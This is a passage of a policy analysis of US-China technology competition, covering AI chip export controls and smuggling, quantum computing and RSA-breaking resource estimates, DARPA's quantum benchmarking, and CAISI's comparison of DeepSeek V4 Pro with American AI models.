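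Other sources offer partial counts. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, perhaps 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. A Reuters investigation found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). At the same price, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, but spending on buildings, networks and smugglers' profits would reduce the number. Court cases include only what investigators have caught, so they set a minimum. Project documents can include plans that never happened.

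Chinese companies that could rent advanced chips did not need to smuggle them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of these chips to companies based in China, even when the chips were going to another country. It did not say whether the ban covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers, and it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

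On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule restricting Chinese-owned companies' remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, when the government published it, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Other accounts give dates from 15 to 19 November. Sellers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million of total processing performance. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

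The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the remote-access limit unless they include generative AI. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign that the chip seller must resolve before shipping.

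The limit counts capacity across data centres that share work, so a Chinese company cannot escape it by splitting one large job between neighbouring buildings. The company might still rent 700 chips from each of 20 unrelated providers. Those 14,000 chips would be little use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they would work quite well for answering users' requests.

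The rule may not survive a lawsuit. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's earlier support for a bill to give it power over remote access suggests it doubted that it already had that power. BIS now says the practice has been illegal since 2023. Its press release described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale saw as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for doing too little about diverted chips.

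For Washington, renting out chips has advantages over smuggling because an American cloud company can see who its customers are and cut off their access. VOA Dari's *هشدار از تلاش چین برای گسترش نفوذ در جهان* (2025) reported that the USCC recommended in 2025 that BIS require tracking technology on advanced chips and look into renting them out. The main danger is renting through foreign companies that have little reason to check who their customers are.

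### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help its Chinese competitors. Huang has said that Nvidia once had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. IDC put Nvidia's share at about 55 percent in 2025 and Chinese suppliers' share at about 41 percent. Huawei gained customers who would probably have stayed with Nvidia, and their complaints and bug reports help it improve its software.

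Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when Washington would license them. The article, published on a small news site, also describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If the plan is real and the chips match Huawei's specifications, the data centre would have the processing performance of about 80,000 H100s.

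China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US export controls of 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The controls made this effort more urgent and led private companies to take part.

The controls also have two different effects that critics do not separate. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, while restrictions on factory equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. So far the second effect looks stronger. TrendForce finds that China's supply of computing power is falling further behind demand, and the Ascend chips sold in 2025 relied heavily on TSMC dies and Korean memory. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concluded that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers and force them to choose between better models now and independence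 from foreign suppliers later.

Pursuing self-sufficiency has also been expensive. RAND's researchers describe some state support as wasteful, including the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies. According to American Affairs, other Chinese chip companies are wary of Huawei's growing dominance. When SMIC uses scarce machines to make Huawei's chips at a low yield, it has less capacity for other customers.

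The H200 episode partly tested the argument that American bans were the main reason Chinese companies bought Chinese chips. If that were true, customers should have returned to Nvidia when the ban on the H200 was lifted, but Beijing held them back. Critics can reply that the ban was lifted too late, because a Chinese company that had watched Washington's reversals would have been foolish to build its business around Nvidia's chips.

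The controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced chips and increased its determination to make them. The slowdown is likely to last until China has a working extreme-ultraviolet machine and its own high-bandwidth memory. If China has both by about 2030, the restrictions on equipment will have gained the United States several years, and the restrictions on finished chips will have helped build up the company best placed to use the new machines.

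### What a monitoring body could add

Industry analysts already do some of this work better than a government could. In September 2023 TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington. About two weeks later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale. Analysts can learn how SMIC made a chip by taking it apart, but they can't learn what share of its chips are defective.

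Analysts cannot see licence files or secret intelligence, and many sell their detailed findings to investors. BIS has the licence files, but when Kessler gave Congress a low figure for Huawei's output, he was running the export controls meant to limit that output. Nvidia benefits from a high figure, which makes refusing to sell to China look pointless. An independent estimate would be useful even if it were no more precise than theirs.

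A monitoring body could start with the factory machines. American equipment makers know what they have installed at SMIC and roughly how many wafers each machine can process, and BIS can require them to answer surveys. The Dutch and Japanese governments could ask ASML and Tokyo Electron the same questions. The answers would give an upper limit on the number of wafers. The body could then combine this with secret evidence on yields and memory, publish a range, and check a year later whether the real figure fell inside it.

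The estimate of Huawei's output matters more to licensing than most of the legal detail in the rules. If all 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 had the performance of an H200, they would supply more than five times Huawei's annual output of computing power at 200,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, but about 1.4 times at 800,000. An official could reasonably refuse the sales in the first case and approve them in the second.

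The November rule gives such estimates another use, because it lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five. A good way to find candidates would be to compare a country's chip imports with the electricity its data centres use. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 100,000 of them need about 150 megawatts. If a country had imported that many and its data centres were drawing 40 megawatts, most of the chips would be either idle until more data centres were built or somewhere else. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

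Figures with this much influence would attract lobbying, so the monitoring body should publish its method and range on a fixed date each year, before anyone knows which licence applications they will affect, and leave each licensing decision to BIS.

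## Who leads in quantum computing, and how can outsiders tell?

On the public evidence, American companies have the best quantum computers and China has by far the largest quantum communications network. The American lead in quantum computing is harder to measure than the gap in chips, because BIS can rank AI chips by one figure for processing performance, but engineers build qubits in several very different ways and have no single figure for comparing them. In TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*, Joe Altepeter, who managed quantum testing at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called the field "the Wild West" because each kind of machine needs its own measures.

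### Why the number of qubits says little

Headlines usually give the number of physical qubits. Atom Computing has built a machine with 1,180 and IBM has built a chip with 1,121, while China's Tianyan-504 has 504. Google's Willow chip has only 105, but Google used it to make a more important advance in error correction.

If each operation fails with probability $p$, a calculation of $n$ operations finishes without an error with probability

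$$P = (1-p)^n$$

Operations on pairs of qubits fail about 0.3 percent of the time on Google's Willow chip. Breaking encryption takes billions of these operations, but at that error rate a calculation with 1,000 of them would finish without an error about one time in twenty, and one with 10,000 almost never would.

Engineers therefore build logical qubits and repeatedly check groups of the physical qubits inside each one for errors. These checks locate them without disturbing the stored information, and an ordinary computer works out the correction. The added physical qubits also make errors, so enlarging a logical qubit improves it only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the added qubits introduce more errors than they help correct.

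Google's team reported in 2024 that its Willow chip was below the error-correction threshold. They stored one logical qubit in increasingly large groups of physical qubits, up to 101. Each enlargement cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, until it reached 0.143 percent per round of checks. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici 2025), a USCC staff paper, describes Willow as having "105 error-correcting qubits". A member of Congress could easily take that to mean 105 reliable qubits, although the experiment produced only one logical qubit.

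The factor of 2.14 is more informative than the qubit count. After $k$ more enlargements, the logical error rate would be

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\Lambda^k}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the rate now and $\Lambda$ is the factor. In Google's layout the logical qubit would then take up about $2(7+2k)^2$ physical qubits. To get from 0.143 percent to one error in a million rounds, Google would need ten enlargements and about 1,460 physical qubits. With a factor of 1.4, it would need 22 enlargements and about 5,200.

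Logical qubits also differ in quality, so comparing machines requires both the number of logical qubits and the number of operations each machine can run before it fails. IBM says users can run calculations with up to 5,000 two-qubit operations on its 120-qubit Nighthawk processor and expects 15,000 by 2028. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*, the US Department of Energy wants companies to demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits and hundreds of millions of reliable operations, and hopes to see such machines in 2028.

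Speed records are less useful for judging who leads. Google said its Willow chip took under five minutes to do a task that would take the fastest supercomputer ten septillion years, and in 2020 a Chinese team made a similar claim for its Jiuzhang machine. Both teams chose tasks that suit quantum computers and have little practical use.

### American and Chinese machines

The best public comparison is between machines whose developers have published error rates. These figures are the developers' own.

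| Machine | Developer | Physical qubits | Errors per two-qubit operation | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (2024) | Google, US | 105 | about 0.3% | One logical qubit; factor of 2.14 |
| Helios (2025) | Quantinuum, US | 98 | about 0.08% | 48 logical qubits |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (2025) | University of Science and Technology of China | 105 | about 0.4% | Factor of 1.4 on a later version with 107 qubits |

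Zuchongzhi and Willow are both superconducting machines, with almost the same number of qubits and similar error rates. The Chinese team showed in December 2025 that Zuchongzhi was below the error-correction threshold, about a year after Google showed this for Willow. Federici's description of "near parity" in superconducting machines is fair, although Zuchongzhi's lower error-suppression factor means that a useful Chinese machine would currently need several times as many physical qubits as an American one.

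Quantinuum is further ahead with a different technology. Its machine, Helios, traps charged atoms and moves them with electric fields, which is slow but accurate. Quantinuum and Microsoft had made 12 logical qubits in 2024, and about a year later Helios made 48. But each of the 48 uses only about two physical qubits, which gives much weaker protection against errors than a long calculation would need.

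American companies are also trying more approaches than Chinese ones. Federici counts more than 150 American companies working on quantum technology and cites a 2025 trade list of 80 leading quantum computing companies, only two of them Chinese. Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly under government pressure to centralise the work. Chinese quantum computers rely heavily on imported cooling equipment, optical parts and control electronics.

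China is quick to turn prototypes into products. In June 2024 a Wuhan team unveiled Hanyuan-1, which uses 100 neutral atoms as qubits. By October 2025 a subsidiary of China Mobile had received one, and Chinese media reported an order from Pakistan. A sale shows that the machine works outside its designers' laboratory, but not that it can do anything an ordinary computer can't.

Comparisons of spending can also mislead. Tame's *Commanding Heights* (2023), a paper for the House select committee on China, cited a McKinsey estimate that China had committed $15.3 billion of public money, eight times as much as the United States. Federici puts American federal spending on quantum research at about $5.1 billion from 2018 to fiscal 2024, and venture capital for American firms at almost as much. The Chinese figure is about one and a half times those two combined, and it counts commitments, which a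 government may not spend in full.

Carlotta Kozlowskyj's judgement that the United States has no meaningful advantage is right in the sense that neither country's machines can yet do anything of military value. Published results suggest that the United States is more likely to build a militarily useful machine first, but one good year of Chinese research could erase its lead.

### Quantum communications

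China is clearly ahead in quantum communications, whose main use is quantum key distribution. In this method, two parties send each other a secret key encoded in single particles of light. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, so the parties can detect the eavesdropper and discard the key. Once they have a key that nobody has intercepted, they use it to encrypt an ordinary message.

China launched the first quantum communications satellite, Micius, in 2016 and finished a 2,000-kilometre fibre link between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. By August 2025 its network had more than 10,000 kilometres of fibre and six satellite ground stations, and it reached 80 cities in 17 provinces. American networks, such as a 200-kilometre test network in Illinois, are mostly for research.

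The Chinese network is less secure in practice than in theory. Light fades in long fibres, so relay stations along the route decrypt the key and encrypt it again. Someone who broke into a relay could read the key without the two parties noticing.

The National Security Agency advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems. It prefers post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical methods that run on existing computers and that experts believe a quantum computer could not break. China's lead is therefore mostly in a technology that American officials decided not to deploy. Experience with it may help China link quantum computers later, though Federici notes that many Chinese systems lack the long-distance entanglement (a shared quantum state between distant particles) that this would require.

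### What it would take to break RSA-2048

RSA is a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can read the messages. In RSA-2048 this number has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to find the prime factors of a number. To factor 15, for example, one can start with a smaller number such as 7 and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. Half of four is two, so the next step is to raise 7 to the power of two, which gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the prime factors of 15 are 3 and 5.

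For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a superposition of all the powers and use interference so that measuring the result is likely to reveal the pattern's length, and the remaining steps are ordinary arithmetic.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that doing so would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both papers assume a flat grid of qubits, an error rate of 0.1 percent and a round of error checks every microsecond.

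Most of the saving came from a method that three French researchers published in 2024. The older approach kept numbers at least 2,048 bits long in the machine throughout the calculation. The newer one works out the remainders for about 21,000 small primes, one at a time, and adds each result to a running total that keeps only 33 bits. The total is slightly wrong but accurate enough to reveal the pattern. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more tightly.

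The 2019 design needs about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations on three qubits. The 2025 design would run on a smaller machine, with 1,399 logical qubits, but needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a project to write the attack as a computer-checked proof, uses the 2019 figures as its baseline.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
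|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| *Factoring 2048-bit RSA Integers in 177 Days with 13436 Qubits*, 2021 | 13,436, plus a quantum memory | 177 days | Small processor with a large memory |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| Later design with denser error correction | about 100,000 | varies | Needs more complex connections between qubits |
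| Later design with neutral atoms | about 10,000 | varies | Atoms that the machine can move around |

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) is the source of the last two rows. It reviews recent estimates and offers its own improvement, a way to look up stored values for several primes at once. With 1,806 logical qubits, its circuit needs 2.55 billion Toffoli gates, 46 percent fewer than Gidney's approach would need with the same number of qubits. The time saved depends on the hardware, and wide lookups would slow down one neutral-atom design.

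*Factoring 2048-bit RSA Integers in 177 Days with 13436 Qubits* (2021) shows why a low qubit count alone proves little. The proposed processor is small because it relies on a quantum memory that no one has built at that scale. Running the same calculation fully in parallel would take about 27 days and 12 million qubits.

Current machines are a long way from all of these designs. Willow is fast enough for Gidney's 2025 design, but its error rate is three times too high and it has roughly one ten-thousandth of the qubits it needs. Helios has a low enough error rate but is much too slow, and its 48 logical qubits are about 3 percent of the number required. The neutral-atom estimate looks closest to being met, because Atom Computing's machine has more than a tenth of the atoms, but those atoms would also have to run error correction for the whole calculation.

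A machine that met the Energy Department's 2028 target would satisfy only part of what Gidney's method requires. The method repeats a calculation about nine times, with roughly 700 million Toffoli gates in each run, and the machine's hundreds of millions of reliable operations would be fairly close to the number needed for one run. But the machine would have 100 logical qubits, and the method needs about fourteen times as many.

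Most of the fall in these estimates came from better, openly published mathematics, so a Chinese laboratory gains as much from Gidney's paper as an American one does.

### Data stolen now

Federici says that China is already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and that the first country with a code-breaking quantum computer could put at risk "essentially all encrypted data". The second claim is too broad, because Shor's algorithm breaks the public-key systems that people use to agree on a secret key. The ciphers that then encrypt the message resist quantum computers much better, so data are safe if the key was shared another way.

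The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to worry. If information must stay secret for $x$ years, replacing the encryption will take $y$ years, and a code-breaking machine is $z$ years away, the information is exposed whenever

$$x + y > z$$

Suppose a hospital starts replacing its encryption in 2026 and finishes in 2031, its records must stay private for ten years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2035. The privacy period ($x$) plus the replacement time ($y$) is 15 years, but the computer arrives in 9 ($z$). Thieves who copied records under the old encryption could therefore read some of them for up to six years while they were still supposed to be private.

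The US government is moving slowly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that none of 24 major federal agencies was fully prepared for the change, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. Many lacked staff who understood cryptography or a way to list the encryption they used. The Pentagon plans to protect its most important systems by 2030 and the rest by 2031.

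### "Quantum First" and the National Quantum Initiative

Along with its 2030 "Quantum First" goal, the USCC asked Congress for significant funding for quantum computers, secure communications and post-quantum cryptography; better laboratories and factories; and a new institute for quantum software.

The commissioners expect the leader to gain a lasting advantage, and they openly base part of their reasoning on an assumption. The commission "presumes" that China is racing to build a code-breaking machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work. A cautious defence planner might reasonably prepare for that possibility, but Congress could easily mistake the assumption for evidence when it reads the recommendation.

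The commission's goal of "quantum computational advantage" is also vague, because the commission doesn't say how to judge in 2030 whether the country has achieved it. In cryptography, the phrase could mean building a code-breaking machine or just being better protected against one. The Energy Department's target of 100 logical qubits is much easier to check.

The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for 'Quantum First' National Goal by 2030* lists other obstacles. Several agencies run quantum programmes with separate budgets and aims, and the United States lacks much of the specialised manufacturing it would need.

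The main federal programme is the National Quantum Initiative, which Congress created in December 2018. It set up a coordinating office in the White House and expanded research at the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and NIST. The initiative was to last ten years, but the law authorised its funding for only five, until September 2023. The House science committee approved a renewal that November, but the full House never voted on it. In January 2026 a bipartisan group of senators, including Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, introduced another, which would extend the programme to 2034. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

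Congress funds agencies year by year, so they can keep working without a renewal, but yearly funding also makes long projects risky. The Energy Department has planned up to $215 million for its 2028 competition, but only $2.5 million of that is fiscal 2026 money. The rest depends on future spending laws.

### How DARPA tests companies' claims

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is the US government's closest equivalent to a monitoring body for quantum computing. Since mid-2024, it has evaluated more than 20 organisations to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It defines such a machine as one whose "computational value exceeds its cost", and generally measures that value in dollars.

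| Stage | What the company must show | Length | Maximum payment | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible design for a complete machine | 6 months | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | A research plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | about 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
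| C | Hardware that works as the plan predicted | about 3 years | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

In Stage A, a company describes its machine in a report and defends it at a review in the fourth month, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026). The evaluators then present their own understanding of the design, which exposes anything the company left vague. They score dozens of items on a scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds", including how the parts connect, how the machine handles errors and where the supplies will come from.

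In Stage B, the evaluators examine how the company would get from its current hardware to the finished machine. In Stage C, they test components and large prototypes themselves. DARPA pays at most half of what a company spends on the project each year in this stage, so the company also risks its own money.

More than 293 experts from 11 organisations, plus DARPA, did the checking, according to *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025). One participant, the University of Maryland, won a contract worth up to $34.8 million in January 2026 (*UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract*, University of Maryland, 2026). An organisation that evaluates machines may be barred from competing as a developer, and evaluators must sign agreements on conflicts of interest and data protection.

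Eleven companies had reached Stage B by November 2025. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) states that the program is not a contest and that companies started at different times. Google is in Stage A because it joined in September 2025, so its place in the table does not reflect the quality of its Willow chip. Rigetti and HPE were in Stage A in 2025 and are missing from the current list, but DARPA also removes companies that are waiting for their next contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether these two failed.

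DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different designs face different obstacles. If each of the six companies in Stage C had only a 15 percent chance, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 62 percent. But the companies share some risks, such as a fall in investment, which would lower that figure.

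The public learns which companies have advanced but not their scores. What it gets instead is the companies' publicity. IonQ called advancing "a significant vote of confidence", and IBM said it validated the company's approach. DARPA plans to share results with interested government agencies. A short public summary of the main technical risks in each kind of machine would help everyone else without revealing trade secrets.

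DARPA's method depends on cooperation because its evaluators need designs, supplier lists, unpublished error data and eventually the hardware itself. DARPA says foreign companies can take part if they comply with American security and export-control laws. Firms from Australia, Britain, Canada and France have done so. A Chinese state laboratory would have little reason to give the Pentagon its plans, and American officials would not want to pay it or tell it how to improve its machine.

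DARPA's quantum benchmarking programme would not measure the gap with China even if Chinese laboratories joined. The *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) rules out tracking "incremental improvements to existing quantum computers", which would make up most of a yearly comparison.

### What outsiders can learn about Chinese laboratories

Federici writes that Beijing advertises its achievements but restricts data sharing and foreign collaboration, and that other scientists have not reproduced most of the reported results. Some of the evidence is stronger than that suggests. The University of Science and Technology of China publishes in leading physics journals, where reviewers can check whether its error rates are plausible. Since October 2025, outsiders have also been able to use one of its Zuchongzhi machines over the internet. If foreign researchers can get access,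 they could run standard tests and compare the results with the published figures.

A monitoring body could also track what the laboratories buy. Chinese machines still depend on imported refrigerators, lasers and electronics, so BIS and its foreign counterparts could look for orders far larger than the known machines require. DARPA's evaluators could tell them which parts are hardest to replace. The evaluators could also apply their Stage A questions to a published Chinese design. They would be unable to answer many of the questions, but intelligence agencies could then look for the missing information.

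These methods can establish only a minimum for what China has achieved. To learn about secret programmes, a monitoring body would rely on the intelligence agencies, which already report to the president, so it would add little unless it had quantum specialists the agencies lack. Smaller machines will also be easier to hide. A machine with 20 million superconducting qubits would need an enormous refrigerated plant, while one using 10,000 atoms as qubits might fit in an ordinary laboratory.

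Because China may be keeping some of its quantum computers secret, a monitor should combine trade records, technical expertise and intelligence, but it should not expect a confident answer. It should report its estimate of China's public machines separately from its guess about hidden ones, with a level of confidence for each. Government agencies need to replace their encryption whatever China has built, so the monitor could probably do more good by publishing each agency's progress.

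## How large is the gap in AI, and why do estimates differ?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The best-documented figure is "about 8 months", which CAISI published on 1 May after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek had claimed a gap of three to six months, and by October newspapers were reporting an American lead of only 3 percent. These figures are based on different tests, groups of models and ways of counting time.

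### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that evaluators can mark the same way for every model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months old at the time.

| Domain | Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
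| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind a puzzle | 79 | 63 | 46 |
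| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition problems | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | School competition problems | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | School competition problems | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in mathematics, although the mathematics tests separate the models poorly because all three scored above 90 percent. V4 Pro was far behind on hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's technical report left out those three benchmarks, and its own results made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6.

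Developers could not easily have trained on the answers to two of the nine benchmarks. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, has shown only a few outsiders the tasks that CAISI used.

CAISI also tried to make the evaluation fair. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors. The 32 percent for hacking is the least reliable figure in the table because CAISI ran only some of those tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the results for the rest.

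### From nine scores to one rating

To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions on one scale. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has a rating $R$, each task has a difficulty $D$, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-R)/400}}$$

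CAISI's software finds the ratings and difficulties that best fit all the results. To rate V4 Pro, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older ones, and weighted the five domains equally.

The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. In May CAISI stated that every 200 rating points multiplies the odds by three. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which is a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, for every 200. A rating 200 points higher would therefore raise a 50 percent chance to 76 percent (75 percent if the multiplier is rounded to three), a 10 percent chance to 26 percent, and a 90 percent chance to 97 percent.

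V4 Pro's rating was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. On individual benchmarks, GPT-5.5's odds were at most about five times V4 Pro's, excluding the one benchmark on which GPT-5.5 got everything right. The gap looks smaller there because each benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves.

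A single rating also treats ability as one quantity, an assumption that fits V4 Pro poorly. It matches Opus 4.6 in science but trails it by 17 percentage points on abstract puzzles. Because the domains count equally, abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the result, even though V4 Pro took only one benchmark in that domain.

### From a rating to eight months

CAISI plots each rating against the model's release date and compares the American and Chinese trends. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If that puts GPT-5's rating near 800, the American frontier rose by a little over 50 points a month between August 2025 and May 2026. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals only about half a month of progress.

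The choice of benchmarks matters much more than that margin. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) published GPT-5's scores in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. GPT-5 and V4 Pro have four benchmarks in common across the two reports, and V4 Pro did better on all of them:

- SWE-Bench Verified: 74 percent against 63
- GPQA: 90 against 87
- SMT 2025: 96 against 92
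- OTIS-AIME 2025: 97 against 92

On these familiar tests, V4 Pro looks better than a model eight months older, though CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports. The finding that the two models are equal must therefore depend heavily on the other tests, probably the hacking, program-rewriting and puzzle tasks. CAISI has good reason to include those tasks because they are harder to prepare for, but someone who trusted them less would reasonably estimate a shorter gap.

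Converting ratings into months involves another choice, because models come out weeks or months apart and seldom get exactly the same score. Suppose the American frontier reached 800 points in August and 900 in December, and a Chinese model released the next June scores 850. Measuring from the weaker American model gives a gap of ten months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better. Measuring from the stronger one gives six months, which is too short. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives eight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a line to each country's models, as CAISI does.

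Release dates also hide how long companies keep finished models to themselves. If American developers hold a model for $h_{US}$ months before release and Chinese ones for $h_{CN}$, then

$$\text{gap between laboratories} = \text{gap between releases} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

If the release gap were six months, and American laboratories delayed release by three months and Chinese laboratories by one, the laboratories would be eight months apart. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, which can change. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, the model solved 80 percent of PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

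### What V4 Pro costs to use

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's claim to be cheap. It found only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (rated 749), that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

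The results vary because the two companies charge differently for different kinds of token. Prices here are per million tokens.

| | New input | Input the system has already stored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Reading a 100,000-token document once and writing a 1,000-token answer would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If an AI agent reads the document, goes back to it 50 times and writes 20,000 tokens, the cost would be about 32 cents with V4 Pro and 54 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

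CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, but customers also pay for failed attempts. It also excluded expensive American models, so its comparison could not show how much a company would save by switching from Opus to DeepSeek. According to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, V4 Pro's output price was $3.96 around September, against $20 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. However, a company that is satisfied with V4 Pro's abilities does not need Opus, so the cheapest adequate American model is the fairer comparison. V4 Pro's September price was already 14 percent above the one CAISI had used, so such comparisons soon go out of date.

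### Other estimates

Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine results from whole benchmarks, rather than single tasks, into its own index, according to its *Methodology*. Stanford University's AI Index took its figure from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The Center for a New American Security gave a range in its 2026 report *Red Lines*, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports the most recent standings from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

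| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, including private tests | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own model and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
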